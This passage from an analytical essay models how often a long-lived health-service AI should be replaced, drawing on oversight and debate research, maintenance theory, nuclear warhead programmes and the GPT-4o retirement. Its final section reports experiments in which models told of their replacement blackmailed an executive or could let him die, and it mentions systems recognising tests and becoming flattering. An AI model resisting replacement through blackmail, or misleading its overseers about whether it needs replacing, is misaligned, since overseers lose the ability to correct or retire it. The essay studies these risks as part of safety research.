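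When the Guard's advantage is very large, the best plan approaches one step for every 174 points of the gap. When the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, since each extra step is another game that the Guard will probably lose. For the lines fitted to Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose with the gap. For Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

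The case for small steps therefore depends on the overseers having a way of checking that favours the checker when both sides are equally able. They might not have one, and taking more steps does not make up for lacking it.

### Later evidence on wide gaps

A related line of research trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers, then measures what share of the gap it closes between the weaker model's score and the score it reaches when trained on correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that chess models closed a much smaller share when the gap was wide. Training through two intermediate model sizes helped, especially for the largest models. In language tasks and in predicting human preferences, however, a wider gap did not reduce the share closed.

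Later experiments mostly found better results when the gap between supervisor and student was small. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reported that recovery fell steadily as the gap widened. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's alignment improved more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion parameters.

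Better methods might make wide gaps safer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on training a strong model under a weak supervisor. The agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap, while two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

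However, a judge can benefit when its helper is much stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments that paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on coding and logic problems. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

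In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known technologies. Human judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Hearing a single AI expert argue one side did not help them. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop might be due to chance. The human judges gained more clearly than the leading AI judges, even though the gap between them and the debaters was wider. But health service overseers who were wrong 42 percent of the time could not safely rely on debate to approve a successor.

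*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites formal guarantees that, under idealised assumptions, some debate protocols favour the truth even against much stronger opponents. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has documented a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Small steps against long study

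Engineers have long argued for small steps. Builders who change a little at a time can usually tell which change caused a fault, and they can return to the previous version. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI made a similar argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems so that people can adapt and correct mistakes while the stakes are still modest. Anthropic describes most AI progress similarly, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

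If the health service replaces its AI after ten years, it might discover that the successor handles consent badly while the previous team still works there and the old system can still take over. If it waits eighty years, many more things will change at once.

Small steps help only if faults show up before they do lasting harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine a plan in which each AI generation gathers the evidence that the next is safe, and developers keep each capability gap small. They argue that the plan could fail even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Developers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm as a test, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much those prove. If they are too optimistic, they may unknowingly deploy a dangerous system. Successive checkers may also share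 training data and blind spots, in which case twenty checks provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

Some risks are no lower in a small redesign than in a large one. Every redesign requires engineers to train a system, transfer the service's records and reconnect the hospitals, and a mistake in any of these can be serious. Pu and colleagues point out that once a system revises the method for choosing later successors, researchers must recheck any guarantees they established for the old method. As the fine-tuning experiments showed, a small change to the training does not always produce a small change in values.

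Longer gaps between redesigns also give overseers more time to study each system. If a fault takes forty years to appear, builders who redesign every ten years might pass it on to three successors before anyone sees it, while builders who redesign every fifty would know about it before they began the next design. But what they learn may reveal little about a successor with a new architecture.

The overseers can partly avoid this choice, because nested oversight does not require the intermediate models to run hospitals. A laboratory could produce a new generation every ten years, use each to check the next, and install only every fifth one. The steps between generations would stay small, and patients would face fewer changeovers. However, each laboratory generation could pass on an error, and none would have shown how it behaves over decades of real work.

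### Redesign risk as a function of the wait

Engels and colleagues also consider oversight repeated every τ years, where any failure means permanent loss of control. If each round fails with probability p, the chance of still having control halves every τ × ln(½)/ln(1 − p) years. At p = 1 percent, that is about 69 rounds, or 690 years at one round a decade. They suggest that holding rounds less often could lower the risk. In this formula, doubling τ doubles the halving time, but only if p stays the same.

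A simple model of the chance that a redesign after T years goes lastingly wrong is r(T) = p0 + c·T^k. The fixed part p0 applies to even the smallest redesign. The constant c sets the size of the part that grows with the wait, and k sets how fast it grows. Suppose p0 is 0.2 percent and the total risk after ten years is 1 percent.

| Risk of one redesign | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
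|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| k = 1 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| k = 2 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 20% | 80% |

If k is below 1, doubling the wait less than doubles the growing part, so one fifty-year jump adds less risk than five ten-year jumps. If k equals 1, the two add the same amount, and only p0 gives a reason to wait. If k is above 1, the single jump adds more, which favours shorter intervals. (The formula works only for modest risks. With k = 2 it passes 100 percent after about 112 years.)

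The four games allow a rough guess at k. In the Elo formula, a small chance of failure grows tenfold for every 400 points added to the gap. The increase over the chance at a gap of zero is proportional to the gap when the gap is small (k = 1), but by 400 points it is growing roughly as the gap to the power 2.6. If abilities rise by the same number of points each year, the same exponents apply to the wait between redesigns. They would be higher if progress kept accelerating, and k could fall below 1 after a plateau, when extra years would add little to the gap.

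Other evidence makes the guess less certain. Stronger Houdinis gained little in Debate and Wargames, and wider gaps did no harm in the 2023 language experiments, so c may be close to zero for some kinds of checking. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a mathematical model of AI systems that help build their successors. The model assumes that each unit of automation adds a constant amount of new, hard-to-monitor behaviour, which amounts to k = 1 if automation grows steadily. The researchers say the real amount could grow faster, because complex work is harder to watch, or more slowly, if monitoring methods carry over well to new kinds of work.

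k is probably somewhat above 1 while AI keeps improving, though nobody has measured it on a real line of successors. The risk may also not follow a smooth curve, since it would jump if a change of architecture broke the tools for inspecting a system's workings.

### Skills that fade between redesigns

Even if AI progress stopped, a long wait would add risk, because the people who know how to carry out and check a redesign retire or fall out of practice. With a redesign every fifty years, about four in five people with forty-year careers would see one, but none would see a second, so each redesign would be done by people who had never done one.

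Researchers have measured this kind of loss in other professions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study in which doctors working without AI help found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI detection and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort could explain some of the fall. American rules require a licensed nuclear reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status.

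Gan and Gan also show why the overseers can't rely on retraining people when a redesign comes up. If a tenth of a team's skill disappears each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, a team whose skill must never fall below 1 has to start at about 1.37. In their model, a better automated checker makes this worse because people have less reason to practise. With the best checker they considered, an organisation caught 99.3 percent of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5 percent when it first failed. With the weakest checker, the figures were 86.8 and 75.0 percent. An excellent incumbent might likewise leave the health service with few people who can check a successor without the incumbent's help.

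### Warheads without explosive tests

The United States has rarely redesigned its nuclear weapons in recent decades. It carried out more than a thousand nuclear explosive tests, the last in September 1992, and has since relied mostly on life extension. Engineers take old warheads apart, replace ageing components, and keep the nuclear design as close as they can to one that the country has tested. The weapons laboratories assess each type every year using experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction and computer models checked against old test data.

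In late 2004 Congress began funding an alternative to life extensions, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Supporters wanted a new design with wider safety margins, less hazardous materials and easier manufacture. They worried that many small changes during life extensions would move the old warheads away from their tested designs, much as repeated patches can move an AI system away from the version its overseers approved. They also wanted younger designers to practise on a real project. Opponents replied that the existing warheads worked, that doubts about an untested design could create pressure to resume testing, and that other countries would see it as a new weapon.

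JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2006 that the plutonium cores of most warhead types would last at least a century, which weakened the case for urgent replacement. In 2007 it found that the laboratories could not yet be sure of certifying the proposed warhead without a test. Congress cut off funding later that year, and the Obama administration ended the programme in 2009. That year JASON reported that it had found no evidence that accumulated changes had made the deployed warheads riskier to certify, and that methods like those already in use could extend their lives for decades. But it warned that unstable programmes and a sense that the work no longer mattered threatened the expertise this required.

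A material codenamed Fogbank is an example of such a loss. Production ended in 1989, and by the time engineers needed more of it to extend the life of the W76 warhead, few records remained and almost everyone who knew how to make it had left. The new batches failed at first, partly because modern purification removed an impurity that the original makers had not known was important. The problem delayed the work by about a year. Similarly, the health service's founders might not document some accident of the original training that made the system respect refusals.

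American policy has since moved towards a middle course. The W87-1 and W93 warheads, both in development in late 2025, are new programmes, but their nuclear components are based on designs the country has already tested or deployed. Since 2015 Congress has also required a programme in which laboratory staff practise the full range of design and production skills, even when no new weapon has been ordered. In October 2025 President Trump called for nuclear testing to resume, but his energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

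The case supports regular practice and small departures from a well-tested design, but the comparison with AI fails in several ways. A warhead has to do the same job in year 60 as in year 1, so delaying a redesign does not make the next one larger. Warhead designers can also check their models against a physical theory and old test results, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how training produces values. On the other hand, overseers can test an AI system's behaviour millions of times without the explosion that a full warhead test requires, although the system may recognise a test and, unlike a warhead, could give misleading evidence about whether it needs replacing.

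Skills are also easier to preserve in AI. The overseers can keep every record of the last redesign and a copy of the incumbent that helped with it, then ask that copy for help fifty years later. The copy will still remember the procedure, though its methods may be out of date. The overseers would still need people who can judge its advice.

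## The interval that minimises total risk

Two simple assumptions about the risks of redesign and ageing are enough to find the interval that makes their sum smallest.

### Balancing the two risks

Suppose each redesign has a probability p of lasting failure, however long the overseers waited for it. Suppose also that a new system starts with no hazard from ageing, and that its hazard, the chance per year of lasting failure, then rises by a fixed amount a every year. (Here a is the yearly rise, not the system's age as in the discussion of staleness.)

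If the overseers replace the system after T years, its hazard has climbed in a straight line from 0 to aT, so it averaged aT/2. The redesign adds p once, which comes to p/T for each year of service. So

average risk per year = p/T + aT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum changes with T at the rate −p/T² + a/2, which is zero when T² = 2p/a. The best interval is therefore

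T* = √(2p/a),

and the average risk at that interval is √(2pa) per year, half of it from redesign and half from ageing.

Maintenance engineers have used this reasoning for decades. Barlow and Hunter (1960), in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, showed that the replacement schedule that keeps equipment running for the largest share of the time also costs least. Under one of their policies, a unit's owner replaces it every T years and repairs any failure in between, and the repairs leave its failure rate unchanged. Nakagawa (1981), in *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure*, gives the cost per year as the expected cost of repairs over the interval plus the cost of one replacement, all divided by T. If a failure costs 1, a replacement costs p and the failure rate rises by a each year, this cost per year is the formula above.

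There is one difference. The owner of a motor pays for many failures, while the health service may not survive its first. But the chance of surviving several intervals is the product of the chances of surviving each, so its logarithm is a sum, and the interval with the lowest sum of risks also gives the best chance of survival. (Strictly, −ln(1 − p) should replace p. At 0.5 percent the difference is negligible.)

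Nakagawa also shows that at the best interval, the unit's current failure cost per year equals the average cost per year of the whole policy. By this rule, the overseers keep the incumbent while its current hazard is below the average yearly risk of the whole policy, and replace it when the two are equal.

The health service example uses p = 0.5 percent and a = 0.00001 per year, both purely illustrative. The hazard rises a tenth as fast as in the earlier linear-hazard example, and it starts from zero. T* is then √1,000, or about 32 years, and the average risk is about 0.03 percent a year. Over 300 years, that adds up to a 9 percent chance of lasting failure.

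| Redesign interval | Accumulated risk from redesign | Accumulated risk from ageing | Chance of lasting failure in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.300 | 0.008 | 26% |
| 10 years | 0.150 | 0.015 | 15% |
| 32 years | 0.047 | 0.048 | 9% |
| 50 years | 0.030 | 0.075 | 10% |
| 100 years | 0.015 | 0.150 | 15% |
| 150 years | 0.010 | 0.225 | 21% |
| 300 years (no replacement) | 0.005 | 0.450 | 37% |

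The table charges p for the first system as well, because its builders could also get its values wrong.

A constant yearly risk, such as an earthquake that destroys every data centre, adds the same amount to each row and does not change T*. Faults that appear only in a new system's first few years count as part of p, since every redesign introduces them again.

Even a rising hazard may not justify a redesign. Nakagawa gives a condition for a best interval to exist. If the hazard rises in a straight line and then levels off at age A, the condition is that aA²/2 exceeds p, which in the running case means A must be more than 32 years. If the world's changes stopped raising the hazard before then, the overseers would do best never to redesign the system.

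The best interval is shorter if the hazard accelerates with age. If the hazard grows with the square of age instead of in proportion to age, but still accumulates to the same 0.5 percent by year 32, Nakagawa's formula for this type of ageing gives a best interval of 25 years.

### What a wrong interval costs

The overseers will not choose T* exactly. If their interval is f times as long as T*, the redesign term is divided by f and the ageing term is multiplied by f. Since the two terms are equal at T*, the average yearly risk is (f + 1/f)/2 times the minimum. The same formula applies if the interval is f times too short, which is why 10 and 100 years give the same result in the table.

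Redesigning at half or twice the optimal interval raises the yearly risk by 25 percent. In the running case, redesigning every 16 or every 63 years raises the chance of failure over the three centuries from 9 to 11 percent. An interval off by a factor of 3 multiplies the yearly risk by 1.67, and one off by a factor of 10 multiplies it by about 5.

The square root also reduces the effect of errors in p and a. If the true p is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is off by only a factor of 2. If the overseers know only that p is between 0.05 and 5 percent, the best interval is between 10 and 100 years. If they choose 32 years, the geometric mean of those limits, the yearly risk is at most 1.74 times the minimum.

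But an interval close to the ideal can still be very dangerous. If p is 5 percent, even the ideal interval of 100 years leaves a 26 percent chance of failure over 300 years, and an interval of 32 years leaves 41 percent. Once the interval is roughly right, the overseers gain more by reducing p or a than by adjusting the interval further. Cutting p or a to a quarter of its value halves the lowest achievable yearly risk, while correcting an interval that is twice the ideal length reduces the yearly risk by only a fifth.

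### If a longer wait makes the redesign riskier

The formula so far leaves out the part of the redesign risk that grows with the wait. Replacing p with the earlier form p0 + cT^k gives an average risk per year of p0/T + cT^(k − 1) + aT/2.

When k is 1, the middle term is the constant c, so T* stays at √(2p0/a). When k is 2, the middle term is cT, which acts like faster ageing and shortens the interval to √(p0/(c + a/2)). When k is below 1, the middle term shrinks as T grows, so the best interval gets longer.

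In the running case, let p0 be 0.5 percent and let the growing part reach another 0.5 percent after ten years.

| Growth of redesign risk with the wait | Best interval | Chance of lasting failure in 300 years | Chance if the overseers keep to 32 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 years | 9% | 9% |
| k = 0.5 | 45 years | 16% | 16% |
| k = 1 | 32 years | 22% | 22% |
| k = 2 | 9.5 years | 27% | 44% |

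If overseers wrongly believe that a long wait is safe, the mistake does little harm when k is 0.5 and a great deal when k is 2. Since the evidence from oversight games suggested that k is somewhat above 1 while AI keeps improving, there is a case for redesigning somewhat more often than the simple formula implies.

### If redesigns get safer or more dangerous with practice

Engineers might get better at redesign by doing it. If each redesign is one-tenth less risky than the one before, the redesign risks add up to no more than 5 percent however many there are, which is a case of the finite-sum condition. This makes frequent redesign attractive. A five-year interval gives about a 6 percent chance of lasting failure over 300 years, compared with 7 percent for a thirty-year interval.

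If each redesign instead raises the risk of the next by a twentieth, as in the earlier example of inherited faults, the chance of failure is 83 percent with a five-year interval and 10 percent with a thirty-year interval.

Redesigning every five years lowers total risk by about two percentage points if practice helps by that much, but makes it very high if errors are inherited at that rate. The thirty-year interval does tolerably well in both cases. Overseers could start with long intervals and shorten them later if they found good evidence that redesigns were getting safer. That evidence would have to come from testing and laboratory work, because a handful of successful changeovers gives little information about a risk of half a percent.

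Practice redesigns that never go into service could also keep skills fresh, as in the American nuclear weapons programme.

### A world that changes quickly and then settles

The yearly rise a depends on how fast the world changes, and there's no reason for that rate to stay constant for three centuries. Suppose a is 0.0001 for the first fifty years, while technology changes rapidly, 0.00001 for the next hundred, and 0.000001 after that, as the world approaches technological maturity. With p fixed at 0.5 percent, the best interval is 10 years in the first period, 32 in the second and 100 in the third.

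A practical schedule would put new systems into service in years 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 83, 117, 150 and 225, with about a 9 percent chance of lasting failure over the 300 years. The best fixed interval, about 22 years, needs twelve or thirteen redesigns and has a 13 percent chance of lasting failure. The varying schedule has a lower risk with only nine redesigns because more than half of them come in the first fifty years, when ageing is fastest.

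The schedule changes if p also falls over time. T* depends only on the ratio of p to a, so if safety research reduces p as quickly as the world settles down, the best interval stays the same. If the early decades combine fast change with poor methods for instilling values, the overseers have to estimate whether p or a is falling faster. A cap on the total number of redesigns doesn't account for this. In the example, overseers who followed the best early schedule under a cap of five redesigns in 300 years would reach the cap by year 50.

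### Patches, and successors that arrive already old

A good patch slows ageing. If patching halved a, the best interval in the running case would grow from 32 to 45 years, and the chance of failure would fall from 9 to 6.5 percent. But patching adds its own risk every year, so the overseers should accept it only if that risk is smaller than the saving of about 0.009 percent a year.

Nakagawa also considers replacing a unit with a used one. A successor that spent x years in testing after its training ended is a used system, because the world has changed since then. Its hazard begins at ax instead of zero, which adds ax to the risk of every year it serves but leaves T* unchanged. Five years of testing would add 1.5 percentage points to the accumulated risk over the 300 years, but would be worthwhile if it also halved p, which would reduce the risk by about 2.8 points. Testing for more than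 about nine years would add more risk than it removed, unless the extra years uncovered more faults.

### Going back to the old system

The calculation so far treats every failed redesign as permanent. If the overseers can detect some failures in time and put the incumbent back into service, only the rest count towards p. If they can undo three-quarters of the failures, the effective p in the running case falls from 0.5 to 0.125 percent, the best interval falls from 32 to 16 years, and the chance of lasting failure over 300 years falls from 9 to under 5 percent. Adjusting the interval alone could not reduce the risk this much.

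The sooner the overseers notice failures, the more of them they can undo. Suppose faults take an average of ten years to show, with the same chance of showing in each year. To catch three-quarters of them, the overseers have to keep the incumbent ready for about 14 years after it hands over. This requires keeping hardware for it, updating its copy of the records, and rehearsing its return. By then the old system is about 30 years old, and its ageing is still modest. Keeping it ready doesn't protect against a successor that hides its faults or does irreversible harm before anyone notices.

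A rollback also returns an old system to service, so the system's age does not reset to zero. Nakagawa analyses the corresponding case in maintenance, where servicing sometimes leaves a machine no better than before. If one attempted redesign in five ended this way and the overseers then waited a full interval before trying again, the yearly risk would be 22 percent higher, and the best interval would fall from 32 to 26 years. Trying again soon makes more sense, because keeping a 32-year-old system for two more years while the builders fix the fault adds less than 0.07 percent to the risk.

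### Replacing several systems in turn

The health service might run four regional systems instead of one and replace them one at a time. If each region kept its system for 32 years, one region would change over every eight years. This would keep the engineers in practice, and the regions would never all depend on a brand-new system at once.

Whether this reduces the risk depends on how far a failure spreads. If failures are independent and stay within one region, each region still has a 9 percent chance of losing its system over 300 years, but the chance of losing all four is about one in 15,000. If one failed system can bring down the others, for instance by attacking them, the chance of losing all four rises to 32 percent, because any of the four could start it. A very capable AI system with bad values might cause this kind of failure.

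In ordinary maintenance, replacing several machines together saves money, so Nakagawa's formula for n machines that share one replacement cost gives a shorter interval. That saving does not apply here because a flaw in a shared design would harm all four regions. The expected harm from a bad redesign therefore grows with the number of regions as fast as the harm from ageing does, and the best interval stays the same.

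Staggering lets later regions learn from earlier ones. Suppose all four regions adopt the same design, and faults again take an average of ten years to show. A region that adopts the design x years after the pilot region avoids the faults that have appeared by then, but receives a design that is x years old. With the running case's numbers and a 32-year interval, the net benefit is greatest when the region waits about five years. If it waits longer than ten, the extra staleness outweighs the benefit of avoiding faults. Eight-year steps would therefore be too slow, since the last region would get the design 24 years late. Patients in the pilot region bear the full risk of every new design, so a fair scheme would probably have the regions take turns as the pilot.

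### Models of growth and existential risk

Economists have modelled the same two kinds of risk for civilisation as a whole. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a hazard that depends only on the current level of technology. Each level adds risk in proportion to the time spent there, so faster progress reduces the total. Stopping permanently at a level with any hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually. The corresponding choice for the health service is never to replace its first system.

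They then let the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is below 1, faster progress through a given stretch of technology lowers the total risk. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, and if it is above 1, faster progress raises the risk. The exponent k works the same way for the size of a redesign. Nobody has measured either exponent well.

The comparison with the growth model is limited because hurrying can reduce risk permanently in that model, where civilisation may pass through a dangerous period and reach a safe one. A redesign only gives the health service a younger system. While p and a stay the same, the risk in the running case at the best interval stays at 0.03 percent a year, and the chance of having survived falls to half after about 2,200 years. The annual risk can fall further only if p or a falls.

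Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason why danger might fall. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rational planner spends more on safety. The hazard then rises at first and later declines. For the health service, this would mean a growing budget for testing successors. The argument assumes that policy responds well, and they acknowledge how much depends on that assumption. In one of their examples, danger grows with technology while safety measures improve independently of it, and a large enough acceleration of technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. The health service would be in a similar position if it obtained more capable successors faster than it improved its tests.

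In a revised version of the same paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the paper on the case where risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate can then be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". The best redesign interval is likewise neither zero nor infinite. The commentary concludes more simply that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger, omitting the quoted passage's qualification that the safest rate can be finite.

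### Models of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's paper on timing models a single launch. The risk of a catastrophic launch starts at some level and falls by a constant fraction each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the usual rate until the launch. Suppose the risk begins at 50 percent. By his formula, the best delay is about nine years if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, and four years if research cuts it by half each year. If research cuts it by only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime.

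The health service has more time than that. In Bostrom's model, people with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years face a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year before the launch. In the running case, the ageing incumbent's annual hazard reaches only 0.03 percent by age 32, about one eightieth of that. Delays that would be indefensible in his setting may add little risk for overseers who already have a working system.

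He also assumes that safety research advances fastest just after the new system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and slows later. That supports building a successor promptly and testing it for a limited period before it takes over. The calculation for used systems also favours limiting the testing period.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the background risk of waiting against the one-off risk of launching. Bostrom summarises its result as a rule to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. Binder calls any estimate of the risk worth accepting very speculative, and was surprised how easily a gamble with a risk of a few percent could seem rational. He adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a reason for caution about who sets the interval.

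Bostrom's aim also differs from the overseers'. He counts the interests of people alive now and leaves the reduction of existential risk across all generations for later work, while the health service's founders have to count patients in year 290. Bostrom advises readers of the forum version not to fixate on the specific numbers. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. For the redesign problem, the useful part of Bostrom's paper is probably its treatment of tests. When he adds imperfect safety tests to the model, the best plan changes from a set date to a rule of launching early if the tests go well and waiting if they don't.

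The overseers could likewise treat T* as a default that evidence can move. They would bring the redesign forward if the incumbent's hazard seemed to reach the average early, and postpone it if the candidate failed its tests. But if they may always wait another year, they might wait forever. Bostrom compares this known weakness of flexible rules to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water every time. A postponement should therefore need a stated reason and a new date.

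### Can anyone know p and a?

The most serious objection to this analysis is that nobody knows p or a, and both may change over time. The 32-year result depends on the values assumed in the running case, and equally defensible guesses could give 5 years or 200.

Counting failures won't settle the matter, for the same reason it could not confirm an error budget. At 95 percent confidence, nine redesigns without a lasting failure are compatible with a p as high as 28 percent, and the overseers would need about 600 such redesigns to show that p is below 0.5 percent.

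p and a will not stay constant either. A tight schedule may make builders rush, so that p rises as T falls. Attackers who learn when the next changeover is due can prepare for it. The hazard from ageing may also jump when a law changes. If such jumps come at random and each adds about the same amount, the hazard still rises roughly linearly on average, and T* remains a fair guide over the long run. Even so, the overseers would do better to redesign soon after a large jump than to wait for the scheduled date.

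The objection is stronger against the 9 percent than against the 32 years, because calculating the chance of failure requires the actual sizes of p and a, while calculating the interval requires only their ratio. Suppose the overseers count serious incidents instead of lasting failures, and find 25 incidents for every hundred redesigns and a yearly rate of incidents from ageing that rises by 0.0005 for each year of a system's age. The formula again gives 32 years, and the overseers would not need to know whether one serious incident in fifty leads to lasting failure or one in five hundred.

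The shortcut works only if both kinds of incident are equally likely to become permanent, and they probably are not. A system with slightly wrong values may resist correction, while one with an outdated idea of the law may accept the new law when someone explains it. If incidents from redesign were four times as likely to become permanent as incidents from staleness, the best interval would double, to 63 years.

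Several measurements would narrow the estimate of the ratio, and researchers could start on most of them now. To estimate p, they could plant known faults in candidate systems and count how many the overseers' tests miss. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so this count may underestimate how many natural faults the tests miss, although not every missed fault would last.

To estimate a, researchers could keep frozen copies of systems from different years and run them all on the same current cases. Comparing copies aged 5, 10, 20 and 30 years would show how fast errors grow with age and whether that growth accelerates. Because the copies also differ in capability, each one's errors today would have to be compared with its own errors when it was new. AI companies already have old models they could use for a short version of this study.

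To estimate k, a laboratory could train several successors from the same incumbent, skipping one generation in some cases and five in others, then count the planted faults that the incumbent and its overseers miss in each. To test rollback, the overseers could hold drills in which a team secretly introduces a harmless fault after a practice changeover and records how long others take to notice it and restore the old system.

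None of these experiments would yield a precise interval. But a tenfold error in the ratio of p to a makes the interval wrong by a factor of about 3 and raises the yearly risk by about 74 percent. Reducing the error to fourfold would lower that increase to 25 percent.

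## Why an old system gets harder to replace

Knowing the best interval between redesigns helps only if the overseers can still replace the system when the date arrives, which is year 32 in the running case. By then a generation of doctors will have trained alongside the system, hospital software will depend on how it behaves, and the system may work against the change. Suppose each planned replacement has a one-in-ten chance of proving impossible, after which the existing system stays in service for the rest of the 300 years. The chance of lasting failure then rises from 9 to about 17 percent, even though the risk of each redesign and the rate at which systems age are unchanged.

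### People who rely on the old system

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred the old model's warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, when 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The protest had delayed the replacement by about six months.

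For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts with the protest's hashtag, #keep4o. Posting peaked around the model's final retirement rather than its first removal. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 28 percent said nothing else was an adequate substitute. Only about 2 percent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, and the figures describe people who had already joined a protest. A language model classified the posts, and Wu has so far checked only part of its work against a human reader's.

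Relying on a model for work and being emotionally attached to it seem to be fairly separate. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the first removal of GPT-4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, but only 6 percent expressed both attachment and reliance on it for work. One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. Longer notice and help with migration would have helped that user a lot, but probably would have helped much less for the Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) who cried all morning.

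Users' attachment can also make a faulty system harder to remove. OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If the health service's system drifted towards telling patients what they want to hear, the overseers would have to remove it against the wishes of the patients who liked it most.

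A tenth of a percent of users could not stop OpenAI from retiring an old model. The health service's system would be harder to replace, because nearly everyone in the country would use it and most of them would have no other.

Software comes to depend on an AI system too. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that developers build programs on the assumption that a model will refuse certain requests, and compares these assumptions to technical standards, which are very hard to change once other software relies on them. A pharmacy program might pass on every prescription without checking the dose, because the current model has always caught the dangerous ones. If an equally careful successor expected the pharmacy program to check, neither would catch them, and patients would die. The paper also describes inertia inside companies, where many departments must agree to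 a new set of intended behaviours and the people who wrote the old set are proud of it.

Replacing an old system can go badly even when few people like it, as Canada's federal payroll shows. In 2016 the government replaced a 40-year-old pay system with one named Phoenix. The reform had a budget of 310 million Canadian dollars and was supposed to save about 70 million a year. Canada's auditor general reported in 2018 that managers had dropped or postponed more than a hundred pay functions to stay within budget, and had cancelled the pilot. They had also cut many of the pay advisers who knew how to apply the government's roughly 80,000 pay rules. By mid-2017 more than 150,000 employees had unresolved pay problems, and without the advisers the government had little prospect of returning to the old system. A Senate committee warned in 2018 that the unplanned costs could reach 2.2 billion dollars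 by 2023.

Phoenix's failure suggests that part of p, the risk of a redesign, comes from everything people have arranged around the existing system, and that this part grows the longer the redesign is delayed. Phoenix was ordinary software with no goals of its own, so its failure is not evidence about value drift.

### Models that learned of their replacement

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Agentic Misalignment* extended the blackmail test from the Claude Opus 4 system card to sixteen models from several developers. Each model had a business goal and, as before, read in a fictional company's emails that it would be replaced and that an executive was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Blackmail almost disappeared when the emails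 contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict with the model's goal. In a deliberately extreme version, the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Anthropic said much the same of the extreme one. The emails gave the model a secret, a deadline and few other ways to act, so the scenario reads like a thriller heading toward blackmail. Anthropic's researchers now largely accept this explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its original training text, including science fiction, had taught it about AI systems. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

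That makes the result weaker evidence of a settled wish to survive, but it should not reassure the overseers much, because an incumbent that plays the part of a threatened machine does the same damage as one that really wants to stay. The announcement of its replacement in year 32 would also closely resemble the start of one of those stories.

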